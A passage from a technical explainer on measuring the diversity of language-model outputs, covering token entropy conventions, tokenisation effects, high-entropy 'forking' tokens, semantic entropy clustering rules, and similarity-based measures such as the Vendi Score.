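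Both conventions are in use. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) divides by each sample's length when estimating the branching factor. Cheng and colleagues define a pooled counterpart, *generation perplexity*, and find that it describes mathematics and coding better, while the per-output figure suits open-ended work such as stories. "Average token entropy" is ambiguous unless a paper names the convention, and the two values can differ by a factor of two, as in the example.

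Length also affects the entropy of individual tokens, since a model can usually predict the next token better when it has more preceding text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four models predicted web text and found that predictions were still improving after about 10,000 characters. A long output might therefore have a lower average token entropy than a short one simply because more of its tokens have a lot of text before them.

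Cheng and colleagues found that longer outputs from base models tended to have less entropy per token. Fine-tuning mostly shifted this correlation from negative towards positive, even when total entropy fell. Fine-tuned models also often write longer replies. Comparing the average entropy per token of base and fine-tuned models therefore mixes a change in the entropy at each token with a change in the number of tokens.

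Sequences can also vary in length. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) splits the entropy of a sequence into the entropy of its length and the entropy of its content given the length. In the yes-or-no example, knowing the length is enough to tell whether the answer is "Yes", so the length accounts for 1 of the 2 bits.

Some researchers normalise the probabilities themselves by length. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) replaces each output's log-probability with the mean log-probability of its tokens, so that long outputs do not dominate the estimate. This changes the distribution being measured. A one-token reply with probability 0.25 and a two-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 are equally likely, but after normalisation the second gets twice the weight.

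Not every measure of diversity depends on length in this way. Karouzos and colleagues compared outputs by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, and found that length did not systematically predict diversity across fifteen tasks. Replies to GSM8K averaged 137 words and replies to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, averaged 142, but the TruthfulQA replies were about twice as diverse.

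### Before or after temperature and top-p

The model's scores define a distribution over next tokens, which decoding settings such as temperature and top-p can change. Cheng and colleagues compute entropy after applying these settings. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1 during training, which leaves the distribution unchanged, so the entropy is the same before and after the settings are applied.

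At other settings the difference can be large. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.96 and another 0.04. The entropy is 0.17 nats, but top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the first token and reduces it to zero. Over a thousand such positions, string entropy would fall by about 170 nats. If a researcher samples with top-p but computes entropy from the original probabilities, the sum no longer equals the string entropy of either the original or the truncated distribution.

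A similar mismatch arises in reinforcement learning when a slightly older version of the model wrote the outputs. In that case, Wang and colleagues compute the entropy with the current model, so the average describes the current model's uncertainty about text that it might write more or less often than the older version did.

Changing the settings can affect wording and meaning unequally. When Karouzos and colleagues switched a base model from its recommended settings to the ones they used for every model, a measure based on distinct word sequences fell by 18%, the embedding measure by 11%, and a measure based on whether outputs entail or contradict one another by only 3%.

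### Other measures with the same name

"Token entropy" sometimes means the entropy of the token frequencies within one finished output, which measures how varied that output's vocabulary is. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses the term this way. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) distinguishes this quantity from the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) computes a third quantity, which measures how much the token at each position varies across many outputs.

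The table compares the three for imaginary models that always write four tokens.

| What the model writes | Next-token entropy (bits per token) | Entropy of frequencies within an output (bits) | Entropy across outputs at each position (bits) | String entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A B C D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A A A A or B B B B, equally often | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B at random at every position | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 4 |

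The first model always writes the same string but has the highest entropy of frequencies. The second and third have the same entropy across outputs, although the second can write only two strings and the third can write sixteen. Only next-token entropy gives the string entropy in every row when multiplied by the string length of four. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* corrects the measure across outputs by adding up the entropies at each position and subtracting the positions' *total correlation*, which measures how much they depend on one another. For the second model, this gives 4 − 3 = 1 bit.

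### Tokens are not a neutral finest level

Different token sequences can produce the same text, because a text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vocabulary containing a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. The text "cab" can then be tokenized as cab, ca + b, c + ab, or c + a + b. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that their paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model.

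During training the model normally sees only one of them, the *canonical* tokenisation, which a fixed set of rules produces. It still gives some probability to the others. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations, and the token sequences for one text form a class in the sense of the previous section. By the chain rule,

H(token sequences) = H(texts) + H(token sequences | texts)

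The last term is never negative, so adding up position entropies can only overstate the entropy of the texts. Geh and colleagues found that, given the word "tongueless", the model Gemma puts 47% of the probability on the canonical split, tong + uel + ess, and 52% on tongue + less. The choice between these tokenisations adds about 1 bit of entropy without changing the text.

For most text the effect is much smaller. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the exact sum over tokenisations is #P-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from a sample of tokenisations. Chirkova and colleagues sampled 30 tokenisations of each passage and compared the bits per character with and without the sum.

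| Model and text | Reduction in bits per character |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.30% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 1.00% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% |

The gap was below 0.5% in most cases and larger for text that had long, complex words or was unlike the training data. Geh and colleagues likewise found that the canonical tokenisation usually holds nearly all of a text's probability. The gap should be larger for models whose developers vary the tokenisation during training, a technique that *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) traces to 2018.

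Models nevertheless often produce non-canonical tokenisations. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits a model saves on existing text when restricted to canonical sequences. The saving equals −log₂ Z, where Z is the share of the model's outputs that are canonical throughout. For three Llama models, the saving was between 0.8 and 1.5 bits per string, which puts Z between about 35% and 57%.

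These results are compatible because one unusual split makes a whole output non-canonical but adds little entropy per token when averaged over hundreds of tokens. An unusual split also adds no entropy if the model always uses it for that word. Geh and colleagues also report that most of the non-canonical outputs they examined were not in English, and many were code or used special characters.

Tokenisation can also change the length in tokens that the researcher divides by. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, gave each of their prompts to several models 100 times and looked for identical outputs with different token counts. An open Qwen model returned the same German sentence once as 26 tokens and once as 28. Where identical German outputs differed in token count, the longest version had up to 15%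 more tokens than the shortest.

Differences in vocabulary cause a larger problem when researchers compare model families. Suppose two models have the same distribution over texts of 2,000 characters, with a string entropy of 200 nats. If one model uses four characters per token and the other five, their outputs have 500 and 400 tokens, and their token-level entropies are 0.4 and 0.5 nats per token. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.1 nats per character for both. Scheibner and colleagues therefore convert tokens to characters, using each model's average of roughly four to five characters per token.

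Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, works the same way and avoids disputes about what counts as a character. But some scripts use several bytes per character, so per-byte figures are hard to compare across languages. Neither unit removes the effect of length, since a longer text still has more characters. Comparing a single model before and after training requires no conversion as long as training doesn't change the vocabulary or the typical number of characters per token.

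### What the average hides

Most positions in a reasoning model's output have almost no entropy. Wang and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B work through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at temperature 1, and collected more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at 20%. The low-entropy positions add at most 0.005 nats to the overall average, while the high-entropy positions add at least 0.134.

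The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step in the reasoning or change its direction. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because the reasoning can branch there.

One experiment set separate temperatures for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats, called forks, and for those below it. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy on AIME considerably more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. The same increase in average entropy can therefore help or badly harm the output, depending on which positions it comes from.

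Wang and colleagues tracked the forks through RLVR, starting from the base model Qwen3-14B. At the end of training, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy had also been in the base model's top fifth. Entropy increased most at the positions where it was already highest and barely changed where it was low. The increases were partly due to the training recipe, which loosened the limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability. Jin and colleagues found that this change alone could make average entropy rise instead of fall.

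In a further experiment, the updates used only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Updates from all tokens | Updates from the top fifth only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

For the largest model, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on only the lower-entropy four-fifths of tokens markedly reduced performance. This is good evidence that the high-entropy tokens matter for learning, but most of it comes from one family of models. Wang and colleagues consider their results for a Llama model less convincing because its scores were low under both methods.

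The evidence that these positions are choices between lines of reasoning is weaker. A model that splits its probability between "thus", "so" and "hence" has high entropy at that position, yet all three may lead to the same next step. Once two sequences differ by a token, they stay on separate branches of the tree of token sequences, even though their meanings can converge at the next word. To find out whether the choice of token matters, a researcher has to continue from each branch and compare what follows.

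The average token entropy can fall even while the most uncertain positions become more common. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this happening during reinforcement learning of a model that reasons about images and text. Between steps 140 and 220, the mean token entropy fell steadily, but tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more frequent. In a hypothetical example, if 999 of 1,000 tokens have an entropy of 0.3 nats and one has 7, the mean is 0.31 nats. If training leaves 995 tokens with 0.2 nats and five with 7, the mean falls to 0.23 nats, although there are five times as many very uncertain tokens.

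The developers suggest that these tokens might reflect more exploration, or harder problems that need more deliberate reasoning. They seem unlikely to be ordinary forks. If the threshold is in nats, as is usual, it corresponds to about 900 equally likely tokens, whereas the threshold of Wang and colleagues corresponds to about two. A model choosing among 900 continuations may no longer be producing coherent text.

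In the same report, the developers tracked token entropy only where the model began a new stretch of reasoning, with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Entropy at these points rose and fell with accuracy on a validation set, and the developers used it to choose which version of the model to keep. They interpret low entropy there as a sign that a model is imitating the style of reasoning. An average over all tokens would have mixed these few positions with thousands of routine ones.

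### Why researchers still use it

Token-level entropy takes little extra computation because the model already computes next-token probabilities to generate text. A single 1,000-token output provides 1,000 entropy values, one for each position. Calculating them does not require deciding whether two outputs mean the same thing, so the result does not depend on a human or automated judge.

Token-level entropy also describes the probabilities that reinforcement learning changes directly. Each output receives an *advantage*, which is positive if its reward was above the average for that prompt and negative if it was below. Jin and colleagues show that when a token with probability p is drawn and its output has a positive advantage, the update raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. A negative advantage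 reverses the signs.

In the customer-support example, suppose the model draws "look up the order" (probability 0.637) and receives a reward. An update of size one changes the four scores by +0.363, −0.202, −0.142 and −0.019. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.75, and the entropy falls from 1.39 bits to 1.13. If the rewarded token had been "deny the request" (probability 0.019), the same update rule would have raised the entropy to 1.73 bits. Likely tokens are drawn more often, so rewarded outputs tend to lower entropy overall. Researchers who want to prevent entropy collapse can immediately see how each update affects this measure.

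Token-level entropy closely tracks variety of wording. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under four settings that pushed its entropy up or down, and compared the entropy with the share of distinct word sequences in its answers to AIME problems. The average rank correlation over the course of training was 0.88, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. Because both measures respond to changes in phrasing, their agreement is not evidence about how varied the solutions were.

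Entropy is much less consistently related to accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a set of coding problems to 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

The relation between token-level entropy and meaning also changes during training. Cheng and colleagues compared entropy per token with the semantic diversity of outputs, controlling for model family, task, prompt and length. The correlation was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. The same fall in token-level entropy may therefore correspond to a different loss of semantic diversity in base and fine-tuned models.

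## Grouping outputs by meaning

Token-level entropy mixes variety of wording with variety of meaning, so researchers who want to measure only the variety of meaning have to compare whole outputs. The usual measure is *semantic entropy*, another name for the meaning entropy H(M) in the chain rule. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to identify questions on which a model's answers are unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to longer answers and to models that do not reveal their probabilities. (Some work on reinforcement learning uses the same name for an entropy based on phrase counts.)

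In the street-closure example, the meaning of every string was known in advance. With real text, a person or a program has to decide which outputs mean the same thing, and the measured entropy depends on those decisions.

### How to compute semantic entropy

The calculation starts with a sample of answers, usually ten, to one question. Farquhar and colleagues draw them at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and allow only the 50 most probable tokens at each step.

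The next step is to compare the answers in pairs. One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other. "Paris, which lies on the Seine, is the capital of France" entails both, but they don't entail it because they don't mention the river.

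An *entailment model* usually compares the answers. This is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large and put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and so entails nothing.

An algorithm then forms the clusters one answer at a time. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins an existing cluster if it matches that cluster's first member, and otherwise starts a new one. If ten answers all match, this takes nine comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

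The last step is to find the probability of each cluster and apply Shannon's formula. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 1.36 bits. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

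Published versions of the method estimate this last quantity differently. Kuhn and colleagues' formula for samples averages −log p over the clusters, weighting each equally. For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.74 bits, while the Shannon entropy is 0.47 bits. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, as Shannon's formula requires, but they first normalise each answer's log-probability by its length, so their result is the entropy of an altered distribution.

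*Discrete semantic entropy* avoids both problems by using the share of sampled answers in each cluster as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for models such as GPT-4, which did not reveal its probabilities at the time, and found that it detected errors about as well as the version that uses model probabilities. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) also uses it, partly because it avoids the difficulties with answers of different lengths. The discrete version is the most suitable for measuring diversity, but *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirms that it tends to come out too low with only ten samples.

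Researchers usually judge these measures by how well they predict errors. The standard score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which groups outputs by meaning, and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

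### Ten answers about the capital of France

Suppose that, of ten sampled answers to the question about France, five just say "Paris", three are long sentences that name Paris, and two just say "Madrid". The table shows the discrete semantic entropy under four ways of grouping these answers.

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the city named | 8, 2 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
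| Short Paris, long Paris and Madrid | 5, 3, 2 | 1.49 | 2.80 |
| Short answers and long answers | 7, 3 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| All together | 10 | 0 | 1 |

For someone who wants to know the capital, the correct grouping is by city. Separating the long Paris answers from the short ones doubles the entropy. By the chain rule, the extra 0.76 bits equal the entropy of the choice between short and long (0.95 bits) multiplied by the share of answers that name Paris (0.8). These extra bits come from variety of wording, which the comparison rule wrongly counts as variety of meaning.

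Putting all the answers in one cluster completely hides the disagreement about the city. Grouping them by length alone wrongly puts "Paris" and "Madrid" in the same cluster, yet the resulting entropy of 0.88 bits is fairly close to the correct value. A plausible entropy is therefore not evidence that the clusters are right.

### Matches that do not form groups

Shannon's formula requires every answer to belong to exactly one cluster. Pairwise matches give such clusters if they form an *equivalence relation*, which means that every answer matches itself, B matches A whenever A matches B, and A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C (*transitivity*).

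Entailment in both directions is transitive in logic, but an entailment model's judgments may not be, because the model makes mistakes. Some comparison rules are not transitive even when applied perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues used one such rule for short factual claims from biographies, because their entailment model was missing some true matches. Under this looser rule, two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

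A model asked ten times when a television service was launched might answer "1 October 1998" four times, "in 1998" twice and "3 November 1998" four times. Each full date entails the year, so "in 1998" matches both dates, but the dates contradict each other. No set of clusters can group "in 1998" with both dates and also keep the two dates apart.

The result then depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the answers. If an "in 1998" answer comes first, all the others match it and the entropy is zero. If a full date comes first, the other date starts its own cluster and the "in 1998" answers join whichever date came first. This gives clusters of six and four answers, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the ten answers are shuffled at random, the entropy will be zero one time in five and 0.97 bits otherwise.

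Requiring entailment in both directions removes the dependence on order if the model makes no mistakes. It puts the year in a third cluster, which raises the entropy to 1.52 bits. But this requirement may be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. Their method separated the two kinds and wrongly flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. They note that the difference between the day and the year probably didn't matter for that question, though it would for others.

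Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order in which outputs are compared. When they inspected the outputs, most matches looked clear-cut and they noticed no problem. However, most of their questions had short factual answers, and longer answers are more likely to overlap partially in meaning.

One way to remove the dependence on order is to put two answers in the same cluster whenever a chain of matches connects them. A single vague answer can then merge two groups that contradict each other, as "in 1998" would here.

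In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024) compare each new answer with every member of a cluster instead of only one. For each pair, they take the higher of the two entailment probabilities, so that a long answer can match a short one, and then average these values over the cluster. The new answer joins the cluster with the highest average unless a separate score for starting a new cluster is higher. With their settings, this score is 0.5/(0.5 + k), where k is the number of clusters so far.

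The score for a new cluster is 0.33 when there is one cluster and 0.09 when there are five. An answer therefore needs much less similarity to join an existing cluster once several have formed. This may be harmless on factual questions, which usually produce few clusters. It is a drawback when measuring diversity, because the rule becomes more lenient as the outputs become more varied.

### Comparison rules

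In the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues list entailment models, general-purpose language models and embeddings as ways to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing. They warn that any measure of meaning is only as faithful as this decision. When a task has a checkable result, outputs can also be compared by their final answers or, for programs, by their behaviour.

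| Comparison rule | Two outputs count as the same if | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | each entails the other, given the question | separates a short answer from a more detailed one |
| Language model judge | a general-purpose model classifies them as equivalent | gives different results with different instructions |
| Embeddings with a threshold | the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a set value | merges sentences that differ only in the key fact |
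| Exact match of extracted answers | their final answers are identical | separates "10 cents" from "$0.10" |
| Functional equivalence for code | the programs give the same results on a set of test inputs | merges programs that differ only on other inputs |

Exact match and functional equivalence label each output separately, for example with the number 42 or a list of test results, and group outputs that have the same label. Unlike the other rules, they therefore guarantee that matches are transitive and that the order of comparison does not affect the clusters.

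A similarity threshold does not guarantee that two outputs match each other when both match a third. Suppose three outputs have embeddings at angles of 0, 40 and 80 degrees in a plane. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.77 for neighbours and 0.17 for the outer two. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle output matches both of the others, but they do not match each other.

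Exact match wrongly separates answers that differ only in form. Kuhn and colleagues graded a model's answers to CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, against reference answers. They found 82% correct by a lenient test of overlapping words, but only 65% by exact match. Exact match works better when every answer has a standard form, such as a whole number.

Functional equivalence ignores how a program works. Two programs that sort a list by different methods count as the same, which suits a user who only wants a sorted list but not a researcher who wants to know how many methods the model can find. Test inputs also cannot prove that two programs always produce the same output. With too few tests, the rule groups programs that behave differently and makes the entropy too low.

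A language model judge is the most flexible choice because its instructions can specify which differences matter, but the best grouping rule seems to depend on the length of the outputs. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first entailed the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters and led to good error detection, but the DeBERTa entailment model worked better for the short claims from biographies. Kossen and colleagues likewise used DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long ones.

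Longer texts are also harder to group because they make many claims. Two biographies of a person might agree about their birthplace but disagree about their career, so neither "same" nor "different" describes the texts well. Resampling a sentence doesn't help much, because one version may describe the person's family and the next their profession.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to break 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated six questions that the claim could answer and had GPT-4 answer each question three times. They calculated the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the six questions to score the claim. This works well for finding doubtful facts, but it does not give the entropy of the distribution over whole biographies. For example, it cannot measure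 whether the model always covers the same facts in the same order.

### Testing the comparison rule separately

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide each method of this kind into two parts. A comparison rule assigns a similarity to every pair of answers, and an *aggregator* turns the similarities into a single number. In discrete semantic entropy, the aggregator forms the clusters and applies Shannon's formula to their sizes. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mainly on aggregators while borrowing comparison rules designed for other purposes.

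They tested the borrowed rules, along with one they trained themselves, on pairs of answers whose relationship was known.

| Borrowed rule | Pair of answers | Same fact? | Mean similarity, borrowed rule | Mean similarity, trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Internal states of a language model | A correct and an incorrect answer with the same last four words | No | 0.87 | 0.35 |
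| Entailment model | The shortest and longest correct answers to a question | Yes | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 | 0.57 |

A good rule would give low values in the first two rows and high values in the last two, but the borrowed rules did the opposite. In one pair, the sentences differed only in whether they named Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The sentence encoder, which produces embeddings, gave this pair 0.91 because the sentences shared their topic and nearly all their words.

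The internal states gave 0.87 because Hoche and colleagues read them at the last token, where they mostly reflect how the answer ends. In the example, a correct and an incorrect answer about who played the Joker both end with "the role in the film".

The entailment model gave 0.29 for short and long answers because "Charles Darwin" does not entail a sentence that also gives the publication year. The same mistake splits the Paris answers in the example above. Hoche and colleagues attribute the 0.27 for bare reference answers to the model's training on complete, well-formed sentences, which prepares it poorly for single words and names.

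Hoche and colleagues chose difficult pairs, so these averages are not error rates. A strict threshold could separate contradictory answers with a similarity of 0.91 from answers with the same meaning only if the latter scored higher. But the same encoder gave an average of only 0.36 to correct sentences paired with bare reference answers. Any threshold low enough to merge most of those pairs would also merge most of the contradictory ones.

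Hoche and colleagues trained their own rule on answers from a Llama model. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions and had another language model mark them as correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. They then trained a sentence encoder, which reads the question together with each answer, so that two correct answers to a question had similar embeddings, while a correct and an incorrect answer had different ones.

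The incorrect answers have to come from the same question. When Hoche and colleagues took them from other questions, the encoder could tell answers apart by topic alone, and the AUROC of one score fell from 0.759 to 0.705, compared with 0.679 without any training.

Substituting the rule into seven published uncertainty scores improved error detection in 120 of 126 comparisons. These comparisons covered each score on six other models, with three question sets per model. The highest mean AUROC for any score rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and the mean for semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73.

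Semantic entropy and its discrete version improved in all 18 combinations. The six cases without improvement involved scores that use degrees of similarity without forming clusters, and a token-entropy score that uses the encoder only to weight tokens. The trained rule was also about 30 times faster than the entailment model, because it processes each answer once instead of every pair of answers.

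These gains seem to contradict earlier evidence. According to Hoche and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues found in 2024 that switching between existing rules helped only a little. They argue that this was because none of the existing rules suited the task. Kaur and colleagues changed both the entailment test and the clustering, but with GPT-4 as the grader, average results on their main measure improved by only 0.2 to 0.7 points out of 100.

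The form of the answers may be another reason. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which made the answers similar in length and structure. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length or form, so their samples probably mixed short and long answers more often, and entailment models handle such mixtures badly. In Hoche and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 with the entailment model, compared with 0.84 with the trained rule.

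Their comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, a general-purpose language model acting as judge, which Farquhar and colleagues used for sentence-length answers. The published scores it started from used only an entailment model, embeddings or token probabilities. The results are good evidence that the comparison rule can matter a great deal, but they do not establish that a specially trained encoder is better than a capable judge.

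### Good error detection does not prove that a rule measures diversity well

AUROC depends only on how a measure ranks the answers. If a faulty grouping rule doubled every entropy, the answers would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but the doubled values would be very misleading to a researcher who wants to know how many meanings a model produces.

Counting clusters of meaning can rank answers nearly as well as semantic entropy, even though the count ignores how often each meaning occurs. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.79 for the number of clusters and 0.83 for semantic entropy. But the two can differ sharply as measures of diversity. Ten answers split nine to one and ten split five to five both have two clusters, but their entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit.

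The threshold that best detects errors may also differ from the one that best reflects meaning. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster only if their similarity was at least 0.5. When they varied this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and was still rising at 0.7. A stricter threshold tends to produce more clusters. Some of the extra clusters could be paraphrases that the rule wrongly separated, but they would still help detect errors if models vary their wording more when they are about to be wrong.

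The new rule is trained on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when it asks for the name of a French river. "The Seine" and "the Loire" are both correct, and a rule trained to group correct answers might merge them. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 open questions like this, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. Merging correct answers does little harm when the aim is to find errors, but it removes the variety that a study of diversity is meant to measure.

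The training also never contrasts two different wrong answers, such as "Madrid" and "Rome". In an example from Hoche and colleagues, two sentences that both name Madrid receive a similarity of 0.98, so the encoder can recognise the same mistake in different words. The example does not show whether the encoder reliably separates different mistakes, which affects the entropy when a model is often wrong.

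Detecting errors and measuring diversity sometimes require different treatment of the same outputs. GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions about biographies. If more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum. That is sensible for a warning system, because the model has not confirmed the claim. But a model that always declines to answer has no diversity of meaning, so its semantic entropy should be zero.

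A comparison rule can also become less accurate when the outputs change. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand on each of two question sets and found about 93% and 95% correct. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and only 61% of the 100 decisions they checked were correct. A comparison of semantic entropy at low and high temperatures would therefore reflect changes in both the outputs and the rule's accuracy.

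Training can cause the same problem. Suppose the model in the Paris example learns to give only short answers, but still names Paris eight times out of ten and Madrid twice. The correct semantic entropy is 0.72 bits both before and after training. With a rule that separates short answers from long ones, the measured entropy would fall from 1.49 bits to 0.72, and a researcher could mistake a change in length for a loss of meanings. To rule this out, the researcher would need people to group a sample of outputs from before training and another from after it, and would then measure the rule's accuracy on each.

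## Measures that use degrees of similarity instead of groups

Sorting outputs into groups means deciding whether each pair is the same or different. "In 1998" has to count as either the same answer as "1 October 1998" or a different one, even though it is closer to that date than "in 2005" is. Several measures instead give each pair a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and compute an entropy from all the similarities. These measures don't require a cut-off, but someone still has to choose the similarities.

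### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure for any collection whose members can be compared in pairs. It takes four steps:

1. Sample n outputs.
2. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair. Each output has similarity 1 to itself.
3. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result.
4. Apply Shannon's formula to the eigenvalues and take the exponential:

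VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Each output can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, as with sentence embeddings compared by the cosine of the angle between them. Each eigenvalue is then the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along one of n perpendicular directions. The shares add up to 1, so Shannon's formula applies to them as it does to probabilities. The same calculation gives the von Neumann entropy in quantum physics, and "Vendi" is short for von Neumann diversity.

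For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The score is an effective number of completely dissimilar outputs. Two outputs with similarity 0.9 count as about 1.22.

Ordinary grouping is the special case in which similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Of the ten answers about the capital of France, eight name Paris and two name Madrid. With the answers sorted by city, K has an 8 × 8 block of ones, a 2 × 2 block of ones, and zeros elsewhere. K/10 has two non-zero eigenvalues, 0.8 from the first block and 0.2 from the second. The entropy is therefore 0.72 bits and the score 1.65, the same as for grouping by city.

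Friedman and Dieng also prove a more general rule for cases where outputs in different groups have similarity 0. The logarithm of the score then equals the entropy over the groups plus the average log-score within them, weighted by group size. This extends the chain rule to allow degrees of similarity inside each group.

The score is undefined if any eigenvalue is negative, which can happen when matches are not transitive. Suppose "in 1998" has similarity 1 to both "1 October 1998" and "3 November 1998", but the two full dates have similarity 0 to each other. The 3 × 3 similarity matrix then has an eigenvalue of −0.41, which has no real logarithm.

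### Leinster-Cobbold diversity

Ecologists faced the same problem earlier. A meadow with ten species of grass seems less diverse than one with ten very different plant species, but both have the same Shannon entropy if the proportions match. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a measure that Leinster and Christina Cobbold introduced in 2012 to account for similarity between species.

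Let pᵢ be the proportion of species i and Zᵢⱼ the similarity of species i and j. The *ordinariness* of species i is its average similarity to an individual picked at random:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The diversity replaces the probability inside Shannon's logarithm with this quantity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ)

A rare species can be very ordinary if it resembles a common one. When different species have similarity 0, ordinariness equals pᵢ and D is the usual effective number. With sharp groups, D equals the grouped value, which is 1.65 for the ten answers about France.

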